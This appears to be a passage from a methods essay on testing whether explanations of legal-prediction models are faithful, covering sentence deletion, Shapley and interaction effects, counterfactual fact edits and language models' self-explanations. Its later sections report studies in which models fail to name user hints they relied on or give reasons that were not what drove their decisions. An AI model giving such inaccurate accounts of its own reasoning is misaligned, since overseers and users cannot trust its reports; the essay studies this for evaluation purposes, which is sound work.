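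Deleting sentences one at a time overstates their combined effect when they depend on each other instead of repeating each other. Suppose another case states the 14 months and the missing hearing in separate sentences, and the model predicts a violation with 0.90 confidence only when both are present. Deleting either sentence or both lowers its confidence to 0.55. Each sentence therefore gets a score of 0.35, and the two scores add up to 0.70, twice the drop from deleting both.

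| | Sentences that repeat each other | Sentences that matter only together |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One sentence removed | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Other sentence removed | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Both removed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Loss for the pair | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Joint effect | 0.30 | −0.35 |

Repetition of this kind is common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for copies of the facts needed to answer questions about reports, slides and other long files. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions relied on facts that also appeared outside the place the benchmark's makers had marked. The figure was 54% for questions about financial reports and 4% for questions about tutorial slides.

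They then tested four models, each on 25 to 32 questions that had such copies and that the model had answered correctly. When they masked only the marked place, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct at this step but became wrong when they masked every known copy. The samples are small, and none of the documents were court cases. But a statement of facts often reports an event and then what the domestic courts found about the same event, so legal texts are unlikely to repeat themselves much less.

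### The "but for" test

Under the traditional legal test of causation, a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened "but for" the act. Lawyers know that this test fails when there are two causes and either was enough to produce the harm. Deleting one sentence from a case applies the same test to a prediction, so it fails when either of two sentences is enough to produce the prediction.

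Pisano, Prakken and Sartor (2026), in *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation*, illustrate the failure with a simplified version of *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, an English asbestos case from 2002. A man worked for three companies that exposed him to asbestos, and exposure at any two of them was enough to cause his cancer. If any one company had protected him, the other two would still have made him ill. None of the three exposures passes the "but for" test, so under that test none of them caused his illness.

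Their remedy is an established alternative called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under NESS, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough for the harm and would not have been enough without it. Each company counts as a cause because its exposure, combined with that of one other company, was enough for the harm.

The same reasoning applies to the detention case. After B is removed, the classifier still predicts a violation, at 0.87 confidence. Removing A as well lowers the confidence to 0.55. The label doesn't change, but A evidently provides most of the support once B is gone, and the same holds for B once A is gone. A tester who wants to know whether a sentence matters should therefore also delete it from texts already missing other sentences.

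Even this has a limit, which Pisano and colleagues illustrate with two gunmen. One shoots a sleeping man dead, and the other, not knowing he is dead, then shoots the body. Either shot would have killed him, but only the first did. Applying NESS here requires knowing what actually happened, and a removal test provides no equivalent information about the inside of the model. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about copies of the same fact. Masking one copy shows whether the prediction depended on that copy, and masking all of them shows whether it depended on the fact, but neither shows which copy the model used.

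### Deleting sets and averaging over them

The most direct remedy for repetition is to delete every sentence that states the same fact, but these sentences can be hard to find. Yuan and colleagues searched for copies automatically and verified the candidates, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one place and masking every copy they had annotated. They also tried masking every place where a key string occurred. This lowered the share of answers that survived by at least as much, but it masked three times as much of the page. In the detention case, a search for "14 months" would find sentence A but miss B, which mentions only "the delay".

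The tester can avoid deciding in advance which sentences belong together by measuring what a sentence adds to many selections of the other sentences and averaging the results. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that the SHAP method is based on, is calculated by adding the sentences in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Two sentences have only two possible orders. Starting from 0.55, A adds 0.32 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its average is 0.17. B adds 0.33 if it comes first and 0.03 if it comes second, so its average is 0.18. The two averages add up to 0.35, the total change from adding both sentences.

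*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which three AI agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them does not lower the score, so single deletion gives none of them credit. A Shapley value would give each agent a third of the points.

But an average doesn't show why a sentence got its score. The two sentences that matter only together have Shapley values of 0.175 each, almost the same as A and B. A lawyer would want to know the difference, because if the opponent disproves one of two facts, the prediction still holds when the facts repeat each other but not when they depend on each other.

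Averaging also does not reveal which source the model used. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion could identify where a claim in a model's answer had come from, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model, deleting single passages scored 0.541, and a method that used 64 random deletions per claim scored 0.507.

Carton and colleagues' method takes less computation to tell repetition from dependence. They return a random part of the rationale to the rest of the text and recompute both scores, using larger and larger parts. If the sentences repeat each other, sufficiency drops slowly as the rationale shrinks, but comprehensiveness drops fast because the returned sentences can replace the ones still missing. If the sentences depend on each other, sufficiency drops fast and comprehensiveness drops slowly. If both drop slowly, much of the rationale is irrelevant.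 The method describes the rationale as a whole but doesn't identify the sentences responsible.

### Measuring interactions

A tester can find out which sentences repeat or depend on each other by measuring their joint effects. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, did this for language models that judge legal cases. Legal experts picked ten phrases from each case, and the researchers ran the model on all 1,024 (2^10) combinations of masked and visible phrases. They expressed the model's score as a sum of two kinds of effect. An AND effect counts only when every phrase in a set is visible, and an OR effect counts when at least one is.

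An earlier version of the work, *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), gives short examples of AND and OR effects. "Legal" and "person" have an AND effect because they form a legal concept only when they appear together. The verbs in "he robbed and assaulted a passerby" have an OR effect because either one is enough to push the model towards a guilty verdict.

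For a set S of phrases, the AND effect is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where v(T) is the model's score when only the phrases in T are visible and |T| is their number. For two sentences this is v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither). In the detention case it gives 0.90 − 0.87 − 0.88 + 0.55 = −0.30, the joint effect from before with the opposite sign. For the two sentences that matter only together it gives 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.55 + 0.55 = 0.35.

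The detention case can also be described with an OR effect. In this description, the confidence starts at 0.55 and rises by 0.30 if A or B is visible, by another 0.02 if A is visible, and by another 0.03 if B is visible. This reproduces all four confidences exactly. A description that uses only AND effects, with 0.32 for A, 0.33 for B and −0.30 for the pair, also reproduces them exactly. Chen, Huang and colleagues choose between such descriptions by minimising the total size of the effects. Here that favours the OR version, which has a total of 0.35, compared with 0.95 for the AND version.

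In one test case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly, and then Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The legal model SaulLM correctly predicted "assault" for Andy. The phrase "slightly injured" contributed 0.47 to the score, but "with a shovel" contributed 0.93, even though Bob used the shovel. Measured by size, 41.5% of the effects matched what the legal experts considered relevant to Andy. The researchers report that over half of the interactions in their experiments were unreasonable, but the share varies a lot between cases. In a fight with a single defendant, 76.9% of the same model's effects were reasonable.

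The exact fit, which they treat as a partial guarantee that the effects describe the model's own logic, is weaker evidence than it sounds. A description with at least as many adjustable effects as masked versions can reproduce any set of scores, whatever the model does inside. Their finding that about 0.5% of the effects were large enough to matter is more informative, because a short list of effects that predicts the model's behaviour is a useful summary even if the model doesn't literally compute with ANDs and ORs.

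### What larger sets cost

Deleting one passage at a time takes one run of the model for each passage and one for the full text, as *AttriBoT* (2024) notes, so a case with forty passages takes 41 runs. Testing all pairs adds 780 runs. Testing every combination would take 2^40 runs, about 1.1 trillion, and each additional passage doubles that number.

This is why Chen, Huang and colleagues stop at ten phrases. They suggest using longer passages as units, or choosing which phrases to examine with an attribution method that takes less computation. But if a tester ranked the sentences of the detention case by single deletion, A and B would score 0.02 and 0.03 and might be left out, in which case their interaction would not be measured.

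Methods that search for the important interactions can handle more text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, report that an earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five units in a text of 100 units. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It masks random selections of the text, runs the model on each masked version, and trains a set of decision trees to predict the results. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because an important interaction among several units usually comes with important interactions among smaller subsets of those units, which guides the search.

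Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for a text of n units. For forty passages, that is roughly 430 to 1,700 runs, which is manageable for a BERT classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model. They didn't test legal cases, but one experiment removed sentences from Wikipedia articles, with 64 to 128 sentences per question, so the number of units is roughly right for a legal case.

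### Length, calibration and sampling

Longer rationales tend to score higher. An explanation that highlights the whole case has a sufficiency of 1 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, but a lawyer learns nothing from it. Scores are therefore comparable only between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues cut each ranking at the average length of the human-marked rationales in the same dataset. One method that Namazov and colleagues tested limits each passage to 2.5% of the text. Matching rationales by number of sentences is not enough, because one sentence in a judgment can be ten times as long as another.

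The scores also depend on how the model's confidence is calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right in about 90% of the cases where its confidence is 0.90. Many models are overconfident. Santosh and colleagues use a common correction called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities. With a constant of 2, the confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50 in the detention case become 0.75, 0.67, 0.525 and 0.50.

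The labels stay the same, but comprehensiveness drops from 0.35 to 0.225. Normalised comprehensiveness rises only slightly, from 0.875 to 0.90, while normalised sufficiency falls from 0.75 to 0.67. So rescaling against a blank text only partly solves the problem.

Probabilities also compress changes near 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 is much smaller in probability than a fall from 0.90 to 0.55. But it is larger in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the scale Chen, Huang and colleagues use, where the falls are about 3.0 and 2.0. Either scale is valid, but a tester should choose one before seeing the results.

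Comparing scores between models is even riskier. Carton and colleagues scored the same human rationales on several classifiers. In five of six datasets, the rationales had lower sufficiency on the most accurate type of model than on much simpler ones. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had stabilized. A higher score for one classifier's explanations may therefore reflect the classifier rather than the explanations.

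Some commercial services return text without probabilities. The tester then has to ask the same question many times, at a temperature above zero, and use the share of "violation" answers as a rough estimate of the model's confidence. Suppose the model answers "violation" in 18 of 20 runs on the full text and in 11 of 20 without A and B. The estimated loss is 0.35, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.25. The loss of 0.02 from deleting A alone would be too small to detect, and reducing the margin of error to 0.02 would take about 1,900 runs of each version. Repetition between sentences is therefore much harder to study through such a service, because the tester has to compare small losses from deleting each sentence alone with a large loss from deleting them together.

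### What to report

A report on a removal test should give both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because a rationale can score well on one and badly on the other. If a rationale contains only one of two sentences that repeat each other, it can be sufficient but have almost no comprehensiveness. If the two sentences matter only together, it can have high comprehensiveness but be insufficient. The report should also give the version of each formula used and the model's confidence on the full text and on a blank one, so that readers can calculate the other versions.

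A report of the score should also state how much text the tester removed, in both words and sentences, and how much the model's confidence falls when the tester removes random passages of the same length instead. DeYoung and colleagues average the results of ten random rankings for this comparison. On film reviews, the random rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.187 for the best method.

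Finally, the score needs an interval. For a single case, rerunning a classifier that always gives the same output adds no information, so the interval should show the spread of scores across random deletions. For a collection of cases, it should show how much the average score might change with a different set of cases. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate this. It repeatedly samples cases from the collection with replacement and recomputes the average each time.

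The samples must consist of whole cases, not individual deletions. A case with ten neutral passages yields 210 sets of four, while a case with four yields only one. In the German part of the Swiss data, 27 cases produced 6,622 deletions of four neutral passages. Treating these deletions as independent results would make the interval far too narrow, and a plain average over them would mostly reflect the few cases with the most passages.

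For the detention case, with invented figures for the random deletions, the entry could read: "Confidence in a violation was 0.90 on the full text and 0.50 on blank text. Removing the two selected sentences (17 words) did not flip the prediction. Comprehensiveness was 0.35 (normalised 0.875) and sufficiency was 0.90 (normalised 0.75). Removing fifty random pairs of sentences of similar length, one pair at a time, lowered confidence by 0.03 on average and by 0.09 at most. Removing each selected sentence alone lowered confidence by 0.02 and 0.03, so the joint effect was 0.30."

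## Editing facts so that the outcome should or should not change

The scores so far compare a model only with itself. No lawyer can say whether 0.55 is the right confidence for the detention case without A and B, because courts don't decide cases from files with sentences missing. If the tester instead rewrites the facts so that the man sees a judge the morning after his arrest, a lawyer can say how the case should come out, and the tester can check the model's prediction against that answer.

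### Deleting a fact and denying it

In an invented theft case, a woman picks up a phone from a café table and leaves with it. One sentence reads, "She knew that it belonged to another customer." A tester could delete this sentence or replace it with "She thought it was her own phone, which was the same model." The replacement makes her innocent, since theft requires intent. Deletion only removes the information about what she knew, which doesn't establish that she lacked intent.

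When the file doesn't mention a fact, the effect on the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule about which side has to prove that fact. The prosecution normally has to prove every element of a crime, so if nothing in the file shows that the woman knew, the court should acquit her. A file that doesn't mention self-defence usually works against the defendant, because in many legal systems a court considers self-defence only if something in the evidence suggests it.

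| Statement in the facts | Who has to prove or raise the point | Outcome if the tester deletes it | Outcome if the tester denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew the phone was someone else's | Prosecution, that she knew | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The victim had not threatened him | Defendant, that there was a threat | Guilty | Not guilty |
| He had no hearing for 14 months | State, that there was a hearing | Violation | No violation |
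| He had no hearing for 14 months | Applicant, that there was none | No violation | No violation |

The last two rows show opposite outcomes for deleting the same statement. A tester who always treats deleting a statement as denying it will therefore mark some correct predictions as errors.

Readers can also usually infer a fact after the sentence stating it is deleted. If the woman hid the phone in her coat and sold it an hour later, most readers would infer that she knew it wasn't hers. When Wang and colleagues had a language model delete evidence from criminal cases, they instructed it to count a condition as still supported if a reader could reasonably infer it from the remaining facts. They also told the model not to replace missing information with a statement that something hadn't happened.

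*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early study, based a removal test on the presumption of innocence. It used the theory that most Chinese criminal judges use, under which a crime has four elements: a person who can bear criminal responsibility, an interest that the law protects, harmful conduct, and intent or negligence. Law students marked which sentences in 685 cases concerned each element. The researchers then deleted everything about one element and expected the model to predict innocence. Most of the five models failed, although all of them were right in more than 80% of ordinary cases.

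The models had few examples of innocent defendants to learn from. The original dataset, CAIL2018, contained none, so An and colleagues added 462 and put about half of them in the training data. Their expected answer is also better justified for some elements than for others. Without any harmful conduct there is nothing to punish, but a reader who isn't told a thief's age will assume the thief is an adult. The deletions also differ in size, since the average case has more than three sentences about conduct and fewer than two about mental state.

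### Edits with a correct answer

A should-change edit alters a fact so that the legally correct outcome changes, while a should-not-change edit alters a fact but leaves the correct outcome as it was. In the detention case, bringing the man before a judge the next morning is a should-change edit, and moving him from Dorva to another town is a should-not-change edit. A tester needs both kinds because a model that always answers "violation" passes every should-not-change test. A model that changes its answer whenever the text changes can look very sensitive to the law if the tester uses only should-change edits.

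Editing facts avoids some of the problems with deletion because the model still reads a complete text. But the edited text has to stay coherent. If the tester rewrites one sentence so that a delay never happened, another sentence in which a domestic court acknowledges that delay has to change too. Someone with legal training also has to confirm the new outcome, which makes these tests much more expensive than deletion.

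In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen and colleagues sort the possible edits into nine kinds, four that should change the outcome and five that should not.

| What the edit alters | Example | Should the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| An element of the offence | Amount stolen, severity of an injury | Yes |
| Mental state | Knowing or unknowing participation | Yes |
| An exception or condition | Self-defence, surrender to the police | Yes |
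| The boundary between similar offences | Theft or fraud | Yes |
| Personal or procedural details | Ethnicity, wealth, level of court | No |
| Wording | Paraphrase, different order | No |
| Immaterial facts | Irrelevant background | No |
| References to the law | A similar statute that doesn't apply | No |
| Pressure on the conclusion | An irrelevant expert opinion, emotional language | No |

The answer in the last column depends on what the model predicts. Surrendering to the police doesn't affect whether a man took a bribe, but it brings in Article 67 of the Chinese Criminal Law, which can reduce his sentence. Surrender is therefore a should-change edit for a model that lists the applicable articles, and a should-not-change edit for one that predicts only the charge. (A tester can also keep the facts and swap the legal provision, a method that suits explanations written by language models.)

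Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of original and edited criminal cases from templates for crimes such as bribery, drug dealing and traffic accidents. Each record lists the edits, whether the correct outcome changes, and the applicable articles before and after. The cases average about 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 in a collection of real cases that the researchers also used.

On should-change edits, GPT-5.2 scored about 0.72 overall for how well its list of articles matched the correct list after the edit. Asking it to reason step by step raised this only to 0.73. A model can earn part of this score by ignoring the edit. In one sample record, the edits to a bribery case include a surrender, which should add Article 67 to the list, but a model that repeats its old answer still gets credit for the bribery articles. On a stricter measure that counts only lists that are exactly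 right, GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, so about three answers in ten were wrong or incomplete, even though the texts were only a few sentences long.

GPT-5.2 also scored 0.74 for "change alignment", which Chen and colleagues define as

change alignment = share of should-change edits where f(edited case) ≠ f(original case),

where f is the model's prediction. This formula credits any change, including a wrong one. If an edit turns a theft into a fraud and the model switches from theft to arson, it still scores a point. An appendix defines the measure differently, as an average score on should-change edits, so it is unclear what the 0.74 counts. If it came from the formula, at least 5% of the lists changed and still weren't exactly right, because only 69% were exactly right. A better measure would require the correct answer both before and after the edit.

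Some records combine several edits, which makes them unsuitable for testing an explanation. The bribery record adds an intermediary and a benefit as well as the surrender, so if the prediction changes, nobody can tell which edit caused it. A breakdown of 296 edited cases suggests that this is common. The correct outcome changed in 42% of the cases listed under wording and in 55% of those listed under noise, presumably because those cases also contained edits that changed the outcome.

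### Pairs that differ in one condition

CAIL-MC, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built for *PROSE*, contains 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. The cases in each pair differ in one decisive condition, so that the facts establish the charge in the first but not in the second. In 35.7% of the pairs, the second case lacks an element of the offence. In 17.8%, the defendant has a justification, such as self-defence. In the remaining 46.5%, the defendant has an excuse, such as a mental disorder or being too young to be criminally responsible.

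Making such a pair takes more than adding an excuse. A blow struck after an attack has ended isn't self-defence, and an excuse for one theft doesn't clear a defendant who committed three. A language model planned and wrote the edits under rules like these, and was forbidden to use phrases that would give away the answer, such as "not guilty". An automatic review then sent faulty texts back for rewriting.

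The lawyers' check covered all 12,564 pairs that survived this process. Two of eight master's students in criminal law first judged each pair independently. They agreed on 88% of the pairs, and a law professor decided the other 1,492. The reviewers discarded 1,086 pairs in total. Two people who each keep nine pairs in ten at random will agree 82% of the time, so 88% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Still, most datasets of this size get far less checking.

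Wang and colleagues first tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as released. In 624 of 1,147 pairs (54%), it classified the charge as established in both versions. Given how common each type of edit is in the dataset, the rates were roughly 37% for pairs where the edit removed an element of the offence, 54% where it excused the defendant and 91% where it justified the act. The last figure may be so high because a text about self-defence still describes the blow and the injury, and a model that relies on those words will classify the charge as established whatever the reason for the blow.

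A second part of CAIL-MC deletes evidence instead of denying it. It takes 270 cases from two other Chinese collections and presents each at four levels of evidence. For the stolen phone, they would look like this:

- **Full:** all the facts that support the charge.
- **Partial but sufficient:** the description of the café is gone, but the facts still establish theft.
- **Partial and insufficient:** everything that shows that she knew the phone wasn't hers is gone.
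- **Allegation only:** "The defendant is accused of being involved in theft."

Wang and colleagues kept the two partial versions as similar in length as they could. This is a control for the removal test, since a model that reacts only to missing text should react about equally to both.

When the evidence was insufficient, Qwen3-8B still labelled the charge "established" in 85% of the texts from one collection and 63% from the other. In a related test on 1,150 cases from CAIL-MC, it gave that label to 97.7% of the texts with full facts and 93.8% of those containing only the accusation. The full facts raised the model's log-odds for "established" by 0.58 on average, but its bias towards that label was so strong that the label rarely changed.

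Wang and colleagues trained a version of the same model on 9,181 of the pairs. On new pairs it detected denied elements, justifications and excuses almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.9. But when given only an accusation, it found the charge established in all 1,150 texts. In its training data, the cases with no valid charge came from edits that altered a fact or added an excuse, never from edits that left evidence out. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from the way the pairs were built. It appears that a model can learn to detect denied elements without learning to notice missing evidence, so the two abilities need separate tests.

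### One decisive fact in 500 cases

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, used a smaller set of edits to test language models they had trained to write out their reasoning in four steps, from the facts to the articles, the charge and the sentence. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The model passed if its article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction.

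A model with 7 billion parameters passed in 43% of the cases before any legal training. It passed in 61% after training on example reasoning, and in 83% after a further stage that rewarded correct and consistent answers. With 500 cases the margin of error is about four points, so the improvement is real. The initial 43% is harder to interpret, because a prison term can drift by a month or two after any edit, and random drift will go in the expected direction about half the time. Running the same count on edits that should not change the outcome would show how much of the 43% is drift.

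Kang and colleagues treat the 83% as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. But the measure doesn't show whether the reasoning mentioned the edited fact. A model could raise its predicted sentence because the quantity of drugs went up, while its four reasoning steps are mostly about the defendant's earlier convictions.

A larger model, which could see the real verdict, wrote the example reasoning used in training. In another experiment, the researchers let this model reason backwards from the verdict, and the final pass rate was 60% instead of 83%. The reasoning in the training examples therefore affects how the trained model responds to facts, though this doesn't show that any particular explanation is faithful.

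### Swapping the name of a court

Edits that should not change the outcome are easier to make, because the correct outcome stays the same. In an early example, Santosh and colleagues swapped the lower court's name, which should not affect an appeal even though that court's reasoning matters. The swap flipped up to about 5% of the labels.

Most earlier fairness studies of such classifiers compared their performance between groups, such as cases from different regions, but cases from two regions can differ in many ways. Swapping the court's name within one case leaves everything else unchanged, so any difference in the prediction must come from the swap. The new court must be one that could have heard the case. If a social insurance court appears to have convicted someone of assault, the prediction may change because the text is absurd.

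The share of labels that flip after edits that should not change the outcome is a baseline for edits that should. If changing the name of the court flipped 5% of the labels, and should-change edits also flipped only 5%, the model would be responding no more to the legally relevant facts than to the court's name.

### From testing the model to testing the explanation

All these edits test whether the model responds to facts as the law requires. To test an explanation as well, the tester needs to record which facts the explanation cites before making any edit. The tester then edits one fact per case and compares the results for cited and uncited facts.

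Suppose a tester edits one fact in each of 100 cases so that the outcome should change. The explanation had cited the edited fact in 60 cases, and the prediction changed in 45 of those (75%). In the other 40 cases, where the explanation had not cited the fact, the prediction changed in 14 (35%).

For this purpose, any change of prediction counts, even a wrong one such as a switch from theft to arson, because it shows that the edited fact affected the model. The formula for change alignment therefore suits this purpose, although it is too lenient as a test of the model itself.

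The gap of 40 percentage points shows that someone who had read the citations in the explanations could have guessed better than chance which edits would change the prediction. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the true gap could be from about 22 to 58 points.

The gap doesn't show that any single explanation is faithful. In 15 cases, editing a fact that the explanation cited did not change the prediction. The citation may have been false, or other facts may have been enough for the prediction, as when B remains after A is deleted. The fact may also have affected only the model's confidence, so the tester should check that too.

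The 14 label changes after edits to uncited facts may reveal omissions in the explanations, or the new facts introduced by the edits may have caused them. For example, "She knew that it belonged to another customer" may have had no effect on the label, while its replacement, "She thought it was her own phone," had a strong one. In that case the explanation was right not to cite the original sentence. The tester can check by deleting the sentence without replacing it. If the label stays the same after deletion but flips after replacement, the new words probably caused the change.

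Some edits can't be used in this way. When the edit adds self-defence, the original text often has no sentence about an attack for the explanation to cite. Justifications and excuses make up 64% of CAIL-MC, and many of those pairs will have this problem. A tester could instead ask for an explanation of the edited case and check whether it cites the new fact.

A more serious problem is that the kinds of fact the explanation tends to cite can account for the whole gap. Suppose 65 of the 100 edits concern amounts and injuries, and 35 concern mental state. The same totals could then break down as follows.

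| Kind of fact | Cited: changed / edits | Not cited: changed / edits |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts and injuries | 44 / 55 (80%) | 8 / 10 (80%) |
| Mental state | 1 / 5 (20%) | 6 / 30 (20%) |
| All | 45 / 60 (75%) | 14 / 40 (35%) |

Among facts of the same kind, whether the explanation cites a fact makes no difference to the effect of editing it. The model's prediction depends on amounts and injuries and very little on mental state, and the explanation usually cites amounts and injuries. An explanation that cited them in every case, regardless of the particular prediction, could produce the same 40-point gap. The tester therefore has to compare cited and uncited facts of the same kind, which takes many more than 100 edits. Here only ten uncited facts concern amounts or injuries, and only five cited facts concern mental state.

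## Testing explanations that a language model writes itself

To compare cited and uncited facts, a tester has to know which facts an explanation cites, but this is often unclear when a language model explains its prediction in its own words.

### Matching a reason to the facts

Suppose a language model reads the detention case, predicts a violation and writes, "The authorities did not act with the diligence that the Convention requires." No sentence in the facts states this legal conclusion. Sentences A and B support it, as do the prosecutor's requests for more time. If a tester deletes A and the prediction stays the same, the reason may be false, or the tester may have deleted the wrong sentence. A paraphrase is easier for a lawyer to match to a sentence in the facts, but no easier for a program. For example, a lawyer would see that "He waited over a year to see a judge" refers to A, but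 the only word the two sentences share is "a".

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. To test sufficiency, they wanted to give a model only the reasons from its own explanation, so they had to turn each explanation back into an input. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and most explanations fit a pattern such as "X is the same as Y", so they used X and Y as the new pair of sentences. They could still rebuild at most 45% of the inputs, and they found no way to do it for a dataset of common-sense questions. Legal reasons are less uniform than the explanations in either dataset.

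### Having the model point to the text

One way around the problem is to let the model do the matching. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a procedure that needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. For the detention case it would go like this:

1. Ask the model whether the facts show a violation. Allow the answers "violation", "no violation" and "unknown", and mention that the text may contain redactions.
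2. Ask the model to redact the text that matters most, so that nobody could determine the outcome without it. Alternatively, ask it to list the important words and let a program redact them.
3. Open a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer, and repeat the question from step 1 with the redacted text.

If the model answers "unknown" once the sentences its explanation relies on are removed, the explanation passes. With this option, the model doesn't have to fall back on a default label when the decisive facts are missing. In law, though, "unknown" isn't always the right answer to an incomplete file, because the burden of proof may settle the case. A tester should therefore also count a switch to "no violation" as a change.

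A model could pass the test by redacting the whole text, which would explain nothing. Madsen and colleagues didn't see this happen in their tests of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. They found that success depended on the model, the task and the form of the explanation. With the largest Llama 2 model, listing important words worked for sentence pairs and very simple stories but not for film reviews. The same model's attempts to rewrite the text so that its prediction would flip worked only for film reviews.

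Those models are now old, but newer ones are similarly uneven. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs to flip their own predictions. The share of successful rewrites rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. When the researchers asked for the key evidence before the rewrite, the edits overlapped more with passages that people had marked but flipped the prediction less often. A prompt that makes an explanation more plausible can evidently make it less faithful.

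Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked four open models whether news articles contained signs of forced labour, then asked them to copy out the passages that supported their answers. Agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 depending on the model and the sign in question. Passages chosen by an attribution method agreed with the annotators' choices hardly more than chance. But masking the passages chosen by the humans, the models or the attribution method lowered the models' confidence by similar amounts, so the models' own passages were not clearly more faithful than the attributed ones.

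In that study, the words that the attribution method ranked highest were mostly in the instructions, such as the definition of the sign, and not in the article. A language model's prediction depends on the whole prompt, so masking case facts may have little effect even if they were well chosen. When Brandl and Eberle set no limit on the number of words, the models returned 80% of the words in short film reviews as their reasons, compared with about 30% for people. Such long rationales would get inflated scores on removal tests.

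Frontier models are poor at reporting what information they used, at least when it is a hint from the user. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models general knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but no more than once in the four repeats.

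Nine of the eleven models named influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named them in 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so being named was almost no evidence that a suggestion had mattered. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it named and the share of the others it correctly left out. Guessing would score 0.50, and the eleven models scored from 0.50 to 0.66. These rates may not hold for case facts. A good answer isn't supposed to depend on a user's hint, so a model may be more likely to omit a hint than a fact such as 14 months without a hearing, which it would be expected to give as a reason.

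Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues ran removal tests on an open model with 8 billion parameters, corrected its "relied on" lines to match the results, and trained it on the corrected answers. The model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A version trained to report the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a user reads.

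The closest parallel to a legal decision comes from medicine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests models that decide whether a patient may join a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the model's stated reasons no longer held, and used another model to discard edited records that contradicted themselves. GPT-5 then reversed its decision in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. In the other cases, the model still rejected the patient even though none of its stated reasons applied. It may have had other reasons that it didn't list, which would make its explanation incomplete. Some of the edits may also have been faulty, since the checking model can make mistakes.

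### Inserting a fact and looking for it

A tester who adds words to a text knows what to look for in the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues trained one model to insert a few words into another model's input, trying several words at each of four places. When an insertion changed the prediction, they counted the explanation of the new prediction as unfaithful if it contained none of the inserted words.

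In one example, the model compared a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction". Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

The researchers also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. Across three datasets and four ways of training a small model, they found that 31% to 59% of the texts had an insertion that changed the prediction but didn't appear in the explanation. These percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because the method searches for failures and finds more the longer it runs. The inserted word may also affect the prediction indirectly, by changing how much weight the model gives to the other words. An explanation that cites those words would then be incomplete but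 not entirely wrong. Atanasova and colleagues argue that it should still mention the insertion, since adding the word changed the prediction.

Checking for the inserted words is harder with legal facts. One of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the insertions, but most insertions were only a word or two long. Suppose a tester adds "A judge reviewed the detention every month" and the model explains its new prediction by "regular judicial oversight". That explanation refers to the new fact without using any of its words. But almost any explanation of this case will contain the word "detention", so an unfaithful one could pass by accident. So someone has to read each explanation and decide whether it refers to the new fact.

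### Asking an observer to predict the model

A faithful explanation should also help its reader predict what the model will do with a similar case. Testing this does not require linking reasons to sentences. An observer reads the detention case, the model's answer, and an altered version of the case in which a judge reviewed the detention every month. The observer predicts the model's answer to the altered case, once without the explanation and once with it. The tester then runs the model on the altered case to see which predictions were right.

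The prediction without the explanation is essential, because a lawyer could guess many of the answers from knowing the law. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

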